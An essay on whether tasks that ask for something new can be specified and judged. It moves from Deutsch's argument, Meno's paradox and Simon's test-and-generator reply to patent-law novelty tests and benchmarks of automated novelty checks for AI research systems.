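# Specifying and judging tasks that ask for something new

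## The argument that a request for something new cannot be specified

Some tasks succeed only if they produce something new, such as a resolution of an open conjecture or a drug molecule nobody has made. Whoever sets a task has to say beforehand what would count as success, and somebody has to judge the result afterwards. For most tasks, a list of correct answers serves both purposes. Spelling tests have such a list, and so do many benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that researchers use to measure artificial intelligence. When the task is to produce something new, a list of correct answers looks useless, because any answer on it is already known.

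David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computation, turned this worry into an argument in *Creative blocks* (2012), an essay for the magazine Aeon. The argument depends on a contrast between two programs that a customer might commission.

Suppose a customer wants a program that converts temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit. She can specify it with a table that lists the correct output for every input she will need, such as 32 for 0 and 212 for 100. (A table from −50 to 50 in steps of a tenth of a degree has 1,001 rows.) Or she can give the programmers the rule F = 9C/5 + 32. In either case, she will accept the program if it gives the right output for every input in the range and reject it otherwise, however the programmers build it.

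The other program has to produce a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies. Suppose the customer again writes a table, this time of explanations she would accept. A program that printed one of them would not meet her request. "None of those explanations would be new," Deutsch writes, since she would have created them herself to write the list. He concludes that only an algorithm with the right functionality would do, and writing that algorithm is the job she was trying to give the programmers.

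Deutsch drew the contrast to support a larger claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a program with every cognitive ability that people have. He has no doubt that AGI is possible, because the known laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, to emulate any physical object, including a brain. He thinks we can't yet build one because we don't understand how people create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks they do it by conjecture and criticism, which means guessing and then looking for what is wrong with the guess. Observations help them reject bad guesses but are never the source of good ones. If that is right, the customer cannot solve her problem by giving the programmers the astronomical data and asking them to derive the explanation from it.

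The abridged version of the essay on the Oxford Martin School's website (2012) omits the passage about the two programs. It keeps the claim that an AGI's functionality is "qualitatively different" from that of any other program, but without this argument for it. Deutsch later extended his complaint to fixed rewards and objectives in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019).

### The argument in steps

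A *specification* is a statement, made before the work starts, of what would count as success. A *reference answer set* is a list of correct or acceptable outputs that someone writes before the task begins and uses to score the attempt. The customer's conversion table can serve as one. A *verifier* is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer without a list of correct ones. For example, anyone can check that 8,051 is 83 times 97 by multiplying, even if they knew neither factor beforehand.

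Deutsch wrote in prose and numbered nothing. Set out in steps, his reasoning about the list goes roughly like this:

1. The task is to produce a new explanation, meaning one that the person who sets the task does not already have.
2. To specify the task, that person must list the explanations that would count as success. *(The listing premise.)*
3. Nobody can list an explanation without already having it.
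4. So the person who sets the task already has every explanation that would meet the specification.
5. So no explanation that meets the specification accomplishes the task.
6. Therefore nobody can specify the task.

Anyone who accepts the first three steps has to accept the rest, and the first is close to a definition. The argument therefore depends mostly on the listing premise.

As I have worded it here, the argument assumes that a specification must contain the desired outputs. That would be a strange way to specify even a temperature converter, since the rule F = 9C/5 + 32 contains no outputs.

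Taken literally, the listing premise fails for the converter, because the customer can specify the converter with a rule instead of a list of outputs. Deutsch's answer is that this rule computes the right outputs, so a programmer only has to type it in. A rule that computed new explanations of dark matter would likewise be the finished program. His full position is therefore that the customer must supply either the outputs or a procedure that produces them, and that either way she has done the programmers' work for them.

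A verifier checks a result, which is different from stating the task or carrying it out. The difference is hard to see in the converter example, because the same formula can do all three. In the dark matter example the three are separate, and critics of the argument have focused on checking, arguing that people can often recognise an answer they could not have produced.

Popper had used similar reasoning about prediction. He argued that nobody can predict today what scientists will discover tomorrow, because to predict the content of a discovery is to have made it already. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* paraphrases the point in a discussion of AI risk. A forecast of a discovery has to give its content, or it forecasts very little. The dispute here is over the listing premise, which is that a specification has to give the content too.

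The numbered steps do not prove that AGI is out of reach, and Deutsch does not think he has such a proof. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), a recorded conversation with the investor Naval Ravikant and the podcaster Brett Hall, he said that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of what it is, and that these matters are about argument.

### Three senses of "new"

The argument uses the word "new" too loosely. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, drew the standard distinction in *The Creative Mind* (1990). An idea is *psychologically* creative if it is new to the person who has it, even if others have had it before. It is *historically* creative if nobody has had it before. Every historically creative idea is also psychologically creative, but most psychologically creative ideas are not historically creative. Studying the thinker's mind cannot settle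 whether an idea is historically creative, because that depends on what everybody else has thought.

A task has a setter as well as a solver, so its output can be new to the solver (Boden's psychological sense), to the setter, or to the world (her historical sense).

In 1994, Mary Tai published a method in the journal *Diabetes Care* for finding the area under a blood-glucose curve. The method divides the area into strips, calculates the area of each strip using simple shapes, and adds them up. Readers wrote in to say that this was the trapezoidal rule, which is commonly taught in calculus courses. Babylonian astronomers used a version of it to track Jupiter more than two thousand years ago. The method seems to have been new to Tai and to the referees who accepted the paper, but it was not new to the world.

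Deutsch's argument depends on newness to the person who sets the task. Once the customer has written an explanation on her list, it is no longer new to her or to the world, but it may still be new to the solver. A program that produced an item on the list without access to it, directly or through its programmers, would have done something creative in Boden's psychological sense. Teachers rely on this whenever they set a problem from the back of the book. The argument therefore does not apply to tasks that ask only for newness to the solver. If a third party wrote and sealed the list, an explanation on it could be new to both the customer and the program, though not to the world.

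Some people doubt that anything is new in a strong sense, because every idea recombines older ones. Deutsch told Naval that the only false word in "creativity is just mixing things together" is "just". He said that a skyscraper draws on earlier ideas, but the ancestors who banged rocks together could not have built one. He made the same point about pterodactyls, whose ability to fly did not exist in their ancestors until it evolved. On this view, someone can have all the ingredients of an explanation without having the explanation. Step 3 also depends on this distinction to be an interesting claim.

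Even if a program's output is new, the program may not have created it. Deutsch allows in passing that programmers could make a discovery in physics themselves and hide it in the program. A customer who saw only the output would find it new and wrongly credit the program. The essay *AGI and The Beginning of Infinity* reports his more general claim that observing a program's behaviour cannot show how much of the knowledge was in the input and how much the program created.

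That may explain an answer Deutsch gave to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman had proposed a test in which a future model, GPT-8, solves quantum gravity (reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity) and explains why it picked that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He still denied that anyone can test for AGI the way they test software. Nobody has a list of acceptable theories of quantum gravity, so he was prepared to be convinced by an answer nobody had specified. But the test he accepted also includes an account of where the answer came from, and being convinced by an answer afterwards is different from specifying it in advance.

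### Why novelty needs a second requirement

Novelty alone is easy to produce. There are 26^100, or about 3 × 10^141, strings of a hundred letters. Even on the generous assumption that humanity has already recorded 10^30 of them, the chance that a randomly chosen string is among those is less than one in 10^111. A one-line program can therefore produce something new to the world every time it runs, but nobody will want the result. The same is true of outputs that look like explanations, such as the hypothesis that dark matter consists of lost umbrellas, which is probably new.

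So every task that asks for something new must ask for something else as well. The obvious additional requirement is truth for a theorem and usefulness for a molecule. Boden's definition of creativity, for example, requires an idea to be surprising and valuable as well as new.

But the second requirement has to be hard to meet, and truth alone often is not. Adding two random fifty-digit numbers produces a true equation that almost certainly nobody has written down before, but no mathematician would count it as a discovery. Agreement with observation can be just as easy to meet. Anyone can invent a story in which a god's mood brings on winter, then another with a different god, and each will fit the fact that winter comes every year.

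Deutsch has his own second requirement for explanations: a good explanation is *hard to vary*. Every detail is needed, so changing one spoils the explanation. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. If the grief were replaced with anger, or the daughter with a stolen necklace, the story would account for winter equally well. The modern explanation depends on the tilt of the Earth's axis. It fails if the tilt is removed, and the tilt implies that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons, as they do. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, tried to connect the idea with quantities that machine-learning researchers can measure, including how far a theory's internals can be changed while its predictions stay the same.

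Deutsch's imaginary customer also required an explanation of dark matter plausible and rigorous enough for an academic journal to publish. That requirement can be written down before anyone has the explanation, and it lists no outputs. But applying it takes referees who can judge an explanation they have never seen, and Deutsch doubts that this helps the customer. He wrote in *Creative blocks* that the human judges in the Turing test, who try to tell a program from a person by conversation, "need to have the target ability themselves".

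## Whether testing an answer requires having it

The worry that nobody can ask for what they don't yet have appears in Plato's *Meno*, written in the fourth century BC. Socrates shows Meno, a confident young visitor, that neither of them can say what virtue is, then suggests that they look for the answer together. Meno objects by asking how Socrates will search for something when he doesn't know at all what it is, and what he will put forward as a candidate. He also asks how Socrates, if he does find the right answer, will know that it is the thing he didn't know.

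Socrates turns these questions into a dilemma. People don't search for what they know, because they already have it. They can't search for what they don't know either, because they don't know what to look for.

Anyone who judges a task of discovery faces Meno's last question, which is how to recognise an answer you don't already have. Deutsch's customer can't list the explanations of dark matter she would accept, but she might hope to recognise a good one when the program prints it. If she can only recognise an explanation she already has, judging without a list doesn't help her.

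Plato's solution was that the soul learned everything before birth, so discovering something is remembering it. That would explain how we recognize an answer when we find it, but it would also mean that we had already learned everything we discover.

### Polanyi's dilemma and Simon's answer

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought that nobody had found a better solution in more than two thousand years. He applies the dilemma to scientific research in a passage of *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), reproduced on the web page *more Meno*. He writes that a scientist either knows what she is after and has no problem left to solve, or doesn't know and has no hope of finding it.

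Scientists do solve problems, so Polanyi looked for a false assumption behind the dilemma. He rejected the assumption that all knowledge is explicit, meaning that people can state it clearly. He thought a scientist with a good problem must already have some sense of the hidden pattern she is looking for, although she can't put it into words. He called this tacit knowledge. If he is right that every discovery depends on it, whoever sets the task may be able to recognise the answer but not describe it beforehand.

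Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, replied that the dilemma can be resolved without appealing to tacit knowledge. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence research, agreed. Simon (1976), in *Discussion*, traced the mistake to the premise that "if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem". He thought Bradie had refuted this premise with an example but had not explained how the example works, so he set out to describe classes of conditions under which the premise is false.

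Simon had made the argument less formally in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which contrasts two descriptions of a circle. The first, a *state description*, defines a circle as all the points at the same distance from a given point. The second, a *process description*, is an instruction to fix one arm of a compass and rotate the other until it returns to where it started. Someone who poses a problem gives a state description of the solution, and the solver has to find a process that produces something fitting it. The solution can be new to both of them, and they can still recognise it by comparing it with the description. For example, someone who has never seen a compass can check whether a drawn figure is a circle by measuring from its centre to points along its edge.

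Deutsch left his customer two options, to supply the outputs or to supply a procedure that produces them. A third option is to supply a state description, which gives the properties the outputs must have. For example, the definition of a circle specifies what a circle is without including a drawing of one or directions for making one.

Simon's reply shows only that the dilemma fails to prove scientists need tacit knowledge, not that they manage without it. It also leaves open how anyone sees a good problem in the first place, a question that interested Polanyi more. Simon (1987), in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, answered partly from his own life. As a student in 1935, he studied how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying people to lead activities on them. Economics had taught him to expect a division in which the next dollar spent on either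 would bring the same return, but he saw no sign that anyone was thinking that way. The mismatch led him to ask how people reason when they cannot work out the best choice, a problem he was still working on fifty-two years later. Nothing in his account requires him to have glimpsed the answer, although one man's memory of his own research is weak evidence about discovery in general.

### A test and a generator

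Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell gave the idea its best-known form in their 1975 lecture for the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. The lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, quotes Meno's questions and answers them with a definition. Stating a problem means designating a test for solutions and a *generator*, a process that produces candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test.

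Someone can know how to test an answer without having a good way to generate one. A beginner at chess can tell whether a king is in checkmate, but Newell and Simon point out that neither people nor machines had any way of generating a strategy that wins against every defence. Players instead generate possible moves and judge them by rough measures that are often wrong.

Sometimes the generator is good enough to lead straight to the solution. One could solve AX + B = CX + D by substituting number after number for X until the two sides match. It is better to subtract CX and then B from both sides, and then divide both sides by A − C. This method avoids wrong guesses because, as Newell and Simon observe, the generator has some of the test built into it.

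For most problems, the specification contains neither the answers nor a recipe for them. Deutsch's temperature converter is an extreme exception, because its formula both generates the answers and tests them. Someone who treats the converter as a typical program will naturally expect every specification to contain the answers or a recipe for them.

### Listing answers and giving a condition

Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, the number used earlier. They can check any proposed pair by multiplying, without knowing the factors or how to find them. The pair 71 and 113 fails because its product is 8,023, and the pair 83 and 97 passes.

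Solvers can generate candidates in different ways. One who tries dividing 8,051 by 2, 3, 4 and so on will find a factor on the 82nd attempt. One who tries only prime numbers will find it on the 23rd. One who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² can rewrite it as (90 − 7)(90 + 7), which gives both factors without a search. The same multiplication, 83 × 97, checks all of their answers.

The setter could describe what she wants with a list containing only the pair 83 and 97. Or she could give a condition, that x and y are whole numbers above 1 and xy = 8,051. Both descriptions pick out the same pair, but only someone who has already factored the number can write the list. She can give the condition without knowing whether anything meets it. If she had asked about 8,053, her request would have been just as clear, but nothing would have satisfied it, because 8,053 is prime.

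This removes the listing premise, the claim in step 2 of the circularity argument that a specification must list the successful outputs. Nobody can list an explanation without having it, as step 3 says, but a setter who gives a condition doesn't list any answers. It therefore no longer follows that she already has every answer that would satisfy her.

People don't know everything that follows from what they know. If they did, anyone who had learned the axioms of arithmetic would know every theorem that follows from them. So a defender of the argument can't show that she had the answer all along by pointing out that 83 and 97 follow from her condition.

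A better objection is that a test can be turned into a procedure whenever a program can list the candidates, because the program can test each one until one passes. This is a fair point for factoring 8,051, where the customer has more or less written the program by giving the test. But if a number is the product of two primes of several hundred digits each, trying every divisor would take far longer than the age of the universe. A customer who asks for the factors of that number has said exactly what she wants, but nearly all the work of finding them remains.

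Factoring 8,051 is a classroom exercise, but the same thing happens with results that are new to the world. In 1769 Leonhard Euler proposed a conjecture which implies that no four positive fifth powers add up to another fifth power. From then on, anybody could say what would refute him. In 1966 L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin reported that a computer search had turned up a counterexample:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

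Both sides come to 61,917,364,224. Mathematicians could state the test for almost two centuries before anyone found a set of numbers that passed it.

### When the judge needs the ability

Deutsch could accept all of this and answer that explanations can't be checked the way factors can. Multiplying factors to check them takes no understanding of where they came from, but there may be no comparable routine for deciding whether a proposed account of dark matter explains anything.

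Deutsch's remark that judges in the Turing test need the target ability themselves is part of his argument against evolutionary algorithms as a way to build an AGI. These programs produce many variants, keep those that score best on a test, and then vary those again. They apply the test so many times that in practice it must be automated. But Deutsch thinks a machine that could tell people from programs by talking to them would already have the ability the search was supposed to produce. If the same holds for explanations, then an automatic judge of explanations would itself be an AGI, and the programmer would have to build one before she could start the search.

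Meno's complaint may have been closer to this than to the general puzzle that Simon solved. Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, argues that Meno was objecting to the kind of definition Socrates had been demanding, which identifies the one thing that makes all the different virtues virtues. Someone who has lost her keys knows what keys are and will recognise them when she finds them. Someone looking for a geometric proof knows what it has to establish and how proofs work. But someone looking for "my nephew's favourite thing to play with" could be holding it and not know. Ebrey thinks a Socratic definition is similarly hard to recognise, because nobody can tell just by looking at a proposal whether it has the explanatory power Socrates wants. Socrates also rules out the usual clues, since he holds that nobody can know what virtue is like, or what its parts are, before knowing what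 it is.

Physicists don't follow that rule. They know a lot about what dark matter is like, including how it affects the motion of galaxies, without knowing what it is. So Deutsch's customer has clues that Meno lacked.

Someone can judge an answer without already having it. A referee can assess an explanation that had never occurred to her, provided that she can follow it and look for faults. Deutsch would probably say that this takes the same creativity as producing one, since he thinks people understand each other's ideas by guessing at them and correcting the guesses. Even if he is right, his customer is a person and has that creativity, or can hire somebody who does. The remark about the Turing test therefore casts doubt on whether she can hand the judging over to a machine that lacks the ability, but it doesn't show that nobody can specify the task or judge the result.

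A machine might not need the answer in advance. It could generate hypotheses about dark matter at random, work out what each one implies, and discard those that conflict with the astronomical data. The Turing test needs human judges because it concerns resemblance to humans, but a computer can compare a prediction with a measurement by itself. On this view, Deutsch mistakes an inefficiency that engineers can work on for an impossibility.

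The inefficiency is severe, though. A computer testing a billion hypotheses every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10^26, but there are 3 × 10^141 possible strings of a hundred letters. Newell and Simon note that if solutions lie at random among the candidates, no system can search for them better than chance. An intelligent search needs some pattern in the candidates and a generator that can detect and use it. An evolutionary algorithm, for instance, needs a measure of which of two wrong explanations is more promising, and a test that only passes or fails finished explanations doesn't provide one. The programmer must also choose a language for writing the candidates, and a new explanation may need concepts that the language lacks.

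These obstacles make it hard to find an explanation, and Deutsch is right that saying "just search" doesn't overcome them. But the customer doesn't need to be able to find an explanation herself. She needs to know whether agreement with the data is a good enough test.

### What the customer could write down about dark matter

One of Simon's own discoveries gives some idea of how far agreement with data can serve as a test. By his account, he noticed some odd regularities in published data, possibly as early as 1936. In one of them, about half of the different words in a book occur exactly once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth occur three times. In 1954 Simon found a formula for these fractions. The share of words that occur i times is 1/(i(i + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 when i is 1, 2 and 3. He could have asked for a formula that gives these fractions on the day he first saw them,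 and arithmetic is enough to show that this one does.

Simon then wanted to know why the formula holds. He imagined a book growing by one word at a time. Whenever the writer reuses a word that has already occurred k times, the group of words with k occurrences loses a member and the group with k + 1 gains one. Simon looked for a process in which these gains and losses balance. A mathematician can check that such a process yields the formula, but this doesn't show that books follow the pattern for that reason. Benoit Mandelbrot, the mathematician later famous for fractals, derived a similar pattern from quite different assumptions, and around 1960 he and Simon argued in print about whose account was right.

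The customer who wants dark matter explained is in much the same position. She can write down many numerical requirements today:

- The proposal has to allow for roughly five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter.
- It has to account for the speeds of stars far from the centres of galaxies, and for the way clusters of galaxies bend light.
- It has to reproduce the pattern of slight temperature differences in the radiation left over from the early universe.
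- If it involves a new particle, the particle must interact with ordinary matter weakly enough to fit the limits that physicists have set with underground detectors.

Once a proposal is written as equations, a program can often calculate its predictions and compare them with the measurements. Nothing on the customer's list is an explanation of dark matter, so the list doesn't reveal an answer. She could also require the proposal to predict something that its rivals don't, though she would then have to wait for an experiment to test it.

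These requirements would let her reject many bad proposals, but they would not narrow the rest to one. Physicists can make several incompatible candidates fit the present evidence by choosing suitable values for the adjustable numbers. One candidate is the axion, a hypothetical, extremely light particle. Another is a family of much heavier particles that hardly interact with anything.

Something similar happened with Mercury. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity implies. Later astronomers put the excess at 43 arcseconds a century, about an eightieth of a degree. Some looked for an unseen planet pulling on Mercury. In 1894 Asaph Hall showed that changing the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016 would remove the discrepancy. In 1915 Albert Einstein derived the 43 arcseconds from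 general relativity, which treats gravity as the curvature of space and time.

Einstein's theory met a requirement that astronomers had written down decades earlier, with no idea that the answer would involve curved space. That is strong evidence against the view that a test must contain the answer. But Hall's exponent met the same requirement, because he had chosen it to do so. Astronomers eventually ruled it out when more data showed that it gave the wrong motion for the Moon. A physicist in 1894 would already have had good reason to distrust it, because Hall could just as easily have picked another exponent if the discrepancy had been different.

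Nobody can yet turn that kind of distrust into a complete mechanical test, or do the same for the customer's demands that the explanation be plausible and rigorous enough for a journal and that it explain the observations rather than restate them. For example, "Galaxies contain something that makes them move as they do" fits the data perfectly but only restates the observations. People apply these standards every day by reading proposals and arguing about them.

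### Predicting a discovery and recognising one

Popper's argument that nobody can predict the content of a future discovery helps show what the customer can and can't do. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he used it against people who claimed to have found the laws of history. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, so if nobody can predict that growth by scientific methods, nobody can predict the course of history by them either.

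In *After Virtue* (1981), the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argues that nobody can predict an invention that depends on a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to include the concept. In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. He describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that he has just invented it, so nobody else will.

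The argument works because the content of the invention is what is being predicted. A person who sets a task doesn't have to supply that content. She could ask, for example, how two people could move a stone that now takes twenty. That request doesn't describe a wheel, and a good sledge might also satisfy it. If someone brings her a cart, she can test it by having two people use it to move the stone.

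Popper and MacIntyre give the person setting a task a reason to word it carefully. She can't predict which concepts the answer will use, so a condition that assumes today's concepts may exclude the answer by accident. An astronomer in 1860 who asked for the mass and position of the body disturbing Mercury's orbit would have had to reject Einstein's later explanation, because there was no such body. Einstein's explanation would have qualified if the astronomer had asked for an account of the unexplained part of the precession of Mercury's orbit.

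Some discoveries also answer a question that nobody had asked. Simon gives the example of a person gathering wildflowers on a mountain who notices gold in the rocks. Nobody had set a test for gold, but he can see that he has found something. People who set tasks in advance can't plan for such finds, which still depend on somebody noticing them.

The setter can list some discoveries to ask for, but she still has to test the answers. She can use a *mechanical check*, such as multiplying two proposed factors, wherever one exists. She can use a *withheld discovery*, asking the system for something the examiner already knows and has kept from it. Simon and his colleagues did something close to this when they gave programs roughly the starting conditions of historical discoveries and found that the programs made the same discoveries. Such a discovery is new only to the solver, so the setter would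 be testing an ability in the hope that it carries over to open questions. Or she can use a *judge*, a person or machine that reads the answer and decides.

Whichever she uses, she also needs a record of what people already know. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that the factors are right, but it can't show whether someone else found them first.

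## Fixing what already counts as known

Someone who wants a new result can't list it in advance, but she can rule out results that are already known. *Prior art* is everything published or otherwise known at a stated date. If she asks for an explanation that passes her other tests and is absent from the prior art on 1 January 2027, she has asked for something new without describing it. The prior art serves as her list of answers to reject, which other people have already produced.

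She doesn't have to write out the list or have read what is on it. "Everything published before 2027" picks out a definite body of work, just as "the prime factors of 8,051" picks out two numbers even for someone who hasn't factored it. But she does need the date, because without it a discovery would stop counting as new as soon as its author published it.

Requiring that a result be absent from earlier work is easier than checking that it is. One earlier paper containing the result proves that it is old, but a search that finds nothing may mean either that the result is new or that the searcher looked in the wrong places.

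### Two tests in patent law

Patent examiners face this problem every day. An American patent application contains *claims*, numbered sentences that set out what the inventor wants the sole right to make or use. Under section 102 of Title 35 of the United States Code, an inventor can't patent anything that was available to the public before she filed, whether through an earlier patent, a printed publication, a sale or public use. (Most of her own disclosures in the year before filing don't count.) To reject a claim on this ground, the examiner must find a single earlier source that contains every element of the claim.

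Checking only for earlier examples leaves a gap, because a combination of known things can pass as new. In 1858 Hymen Lipman patented a pencil with an eraser set into one end. Pencils and erasers were both old, but an examiner who could find no earlier pencil with a built-in eraser would have had to call the combination new. The Supreme Court invalidated the patent in 1875 on the ground that joining the pencil and eraser did not change what either one did.

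Congress put a general version of that requirement into section 103 in 1952. An inventor can't get a patent if, when she filed, the invention as a whole would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Under this section, the examiner may combine several sources if he can explain why such a person would have put them together.

Under section 102, an invention must not already be in the record, and under section 103, it must not be something a competent person could easily have made from the record. Anyone asking for something new might want both tests, since the sum of two random fifty-digit numbers would pass the first but not the second.

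The drawback is that somebody has to imagine this ordinary practitioner and guess what she would have thought of, without being swayed by having seen the answer. American courts therefore also consider indirect evidence, such as whether other people had tried to solve the problem and failed. That evidence is often on record, and the person setting a task can look for it before she has an answer. For example, if good mathematicians have tried and failed to prove a conjecture for fifty years, that is some evidence that its proof won't be obvious.

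The law also has to define "available to the public". An unpublished draft in somebody's drawer would not qualify, but in 1986 an American court held that a doctoral thesis did, because a German university library had catalogued and shelved it, regardless of how few people had opened it.

### An automated check, step by step

Some AI systems now propose research ideas, run the experiments and write up the results. Most include a *novelty check*, which searches earlier work and rejects proposals that already appear in it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, describe a novelty check called ClaimNov, which compares a proposal with earlier papers claim by claim, somewhat as a patent examiner does.

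ClaimNov first has a small language model write out the proposal's main claims, usually two or three, and label each as a new problem, method, resource (such as a dataset) or result. It has already done the same for a pool of earlier papers. It then converts each claim into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the nearest claims of the same type from the pool. It takes at most one from each paper and up to 40 in all.

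Next, the small model rates how far each retrieved claim covers the new one, from 1 for unrelated to 5 for full coverage. The program turns a rating r into (r − 1)/4, so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1. It sorts these values from highest to lowest and takes a weighted average in which each value counts half as much as the one before. If a claim had only three matches, rated 4, 3 and 3, its coverage would be

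(0.75 + 0.5/2 + 0.5/4) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) ≈ 0.64

and its novelty would be 1 − 0.64, or 0.36.

The program then takes a weighted average of the claims' novelty scores. A problem has a weight of 0.4, a result 0.3, a method 0.2 and a resource 0.1. These weights reflect a guess about what matters in AI research. One worked example is a proposal for a way to stop a learning system from changing too much in a single update. Its two method claims scored 0.39 each, its result 0.38 and its problem 0.75, so the whole proposal scored 0.52.

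Liu and colleagues found that that number put claims in a sensible order somewhat more often than chance, but that no cut-off separated new claims from old ones well. A stronger model therefore reads the claims beside their closest matches and decides whether any one paper already tackles the same core problem in the same core way. For the proposal about updates, the model correctly answered yes and named the paper that the proposal had copied in disguise. When the researchers took that paper out of the pool, the same proposal passed.

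ClaimNov asks the stronger model a question close to the one in section 102, since both look for a single earlier source. ClaimNov has no counterpart to section 103, so a proposal to put an eraser on a pencil would pass if no paper in the pool had done it.

### Testing a check on known copies

A novelty check needs testing too. Experts often disagree about whether an idea is new, so Liu and colleagues constructed most of their test cases instead of using ideas whose novelty experts had already settled.

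To get ideas that were known not to be new, the researchers took 100 papers that the machine-learning conference ICML had singled out in 2026. All had appeared after the judging model's training ended, so it could not recognise them from training. A language model rewrote each paper as a new proposal in four ways, ranging from a change of voice to a complete restructuring meant to look unrelated to a hurried reader. The result was 380 usable rewrites, each paired with a pool of up to 20 papers that included the original.

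For new ideas, they had a model write 3,000 follow-ups to 30 recent papers. They kept 400 in which at least one contribution appeared in later papers and a second model found no contribution already established by the nearest earlier papers.

A check's *catch rate* is the share of non-novel proposals it rejects, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of novel ones it rejects. ClaimNov rejected 367 of the 380 disguises, a catch rate of 97%, and 6 of the 400 later-realised ideas, a false-alarm rate of 1.5%.

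The researchers ran seven older checks on the same proposals. Five came from systems that automate research: two versions of the AI Scientist, CoI-Agent, ResearchAgent and AutoResearchClaw, whose check only compares words. The sixth came from ScholarEval, a tool for assessing research plans, and the seventh was a filter that Chenglei Si and colleagues had built for a study of machine-written ideas.

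| Check | Disguises rejected (of 380) | Same disguises rejected with the original removed | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
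| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

A catch rate means little without the rate of false rejections. Si and colleagues' filter caught every copy, but it also rejected nearly everything else, so a program that always printed "not novel" would have done about as well. ScholarEval made the opposite mistake and accepted too much, partly because it doesn't come with a pass mark and the testers had to choose one. At the best pass mark they could find afterwards, it caught 359 disguises and rejected 29.5% of the later-realised ideas.

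CoI-Agent did almost as well as ClaimNov. The difference was not statistically significant after the researchers accounted for many test proposals coming from the same few papers, though ClaimNov's final judgement cost about a quarter as much.

Good research also reuses old material, so a check that rejects every proposal containing some would be useless. Liu and colleagues tried a stricter version of ClaimNov that failed a proposal whenever an earlier paper seemed to cover its central claim. It caught all 380 disguises but also rejected 57% of the later-realised ideas.

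To test partly old work, they collected 160 conference submissions where a reviewer had complained that an earlier paper already established one of the contributions. ClaimNov rejected only 3% of the submissions that the conference had accepted, compared with 10% for CoI-Agent and 81% for Si and colleagues' filter. But it ranked the earlier paper the reviewer had named first for only 21% of submissions, while choosing the paper with the most similar embedding found it for 37%. The complaints are unreliable evidence, because annotators who checked 100 of them judged only 59 to be real disputes about novelty.

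The researchers also added a known contribution to each of 100 of the later-realised ideas. ClaimNov accepted 91 of these mixed proposals, and CoI-Agent accepted 76. ClaimNov named the source of the borrowed part in 25 cases, so it is better at accepting mixed proposals than at showing which part is old.

### Moving the baseline

In the third column of the table, the proposal stays fixed and the prior art changes. A tester can do this without knowing how novel the proposal is in absolute terms. Software engineers use the same method to test programs whose correct output they don't know. Someone testing a route planner may not know the shortest distance from Leeds to Bristol, but she knows that closing a road can't shorten it.

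Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, turned this method into a set of tests based on three axioms. A paper's novelty score should fall as the pool of earlier work covers more of its content, rise as the pool becomes less relevant to the paper, and fall as the pool's dates move later, since more ideas have become public by then. The researchers sampled 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research, changed the pools, and counted how often each system's score moved the right way. Guessing would be right half the time on a simple comparison.

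The method that takes the least compute did best at finding copies. It measures the distance between a paper's embedding and that of its nearest neighbour, and its score fell for practically every paper when Liu and Zhai put an exact copy or a paraphrase in the pool. When they instead took a quarter of a paper's claims, reworded them and scattered them among different earlier papers, the score fell only 66% of the time, because no single neighbour looked much like the paper.

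Systems built on language models were often less reliable. The AI Scientist's check responded to an exact copy for 70% of the papers it judged. RAG-Novelty, in which a model rates a paper after retrieving related work, responded for 28%, and in most of the other cases its score did not change at all. OpenNovelty, which looks for evidence against each contribution separately, did much better in a smaller trial on two areas. It traced every exact copy and about three-quarters of the scattered claims, with no false alarms on 99 unaltered pools.

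A paper should score as less novel when compared with work published after it than with work published just before it, because later authors absorb its ideas. None of the scoring systems reliably scored papers this way.

The ICLR conference had its reviewers rate submissions for novelty in 2022 and 2023, and Liu and Zhai checked how well the systems agreed with those ratings. They used papers on which reviewers agreed strongly, half rated very high for novelty and half very low. RAG-Novelty was the only system that matched the reviewers well, with a correlation of 0.69 for technical novelty, where 1 would mean it ranked the papers in the same order as the reviewers.

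Yet the same system usually failed to detect a copy of the paper even when it was given one. When Liu and Zhai replaced the related work it had retrieved with material for some other paper, the correlation hardly changed, so it had been judging from the title and abstract alone. The correlation disappeared when they looked only at accepted papers. Reviewers had rated better papers as more novel, so a system could agree with them by detecting quality and ignoring prior art.

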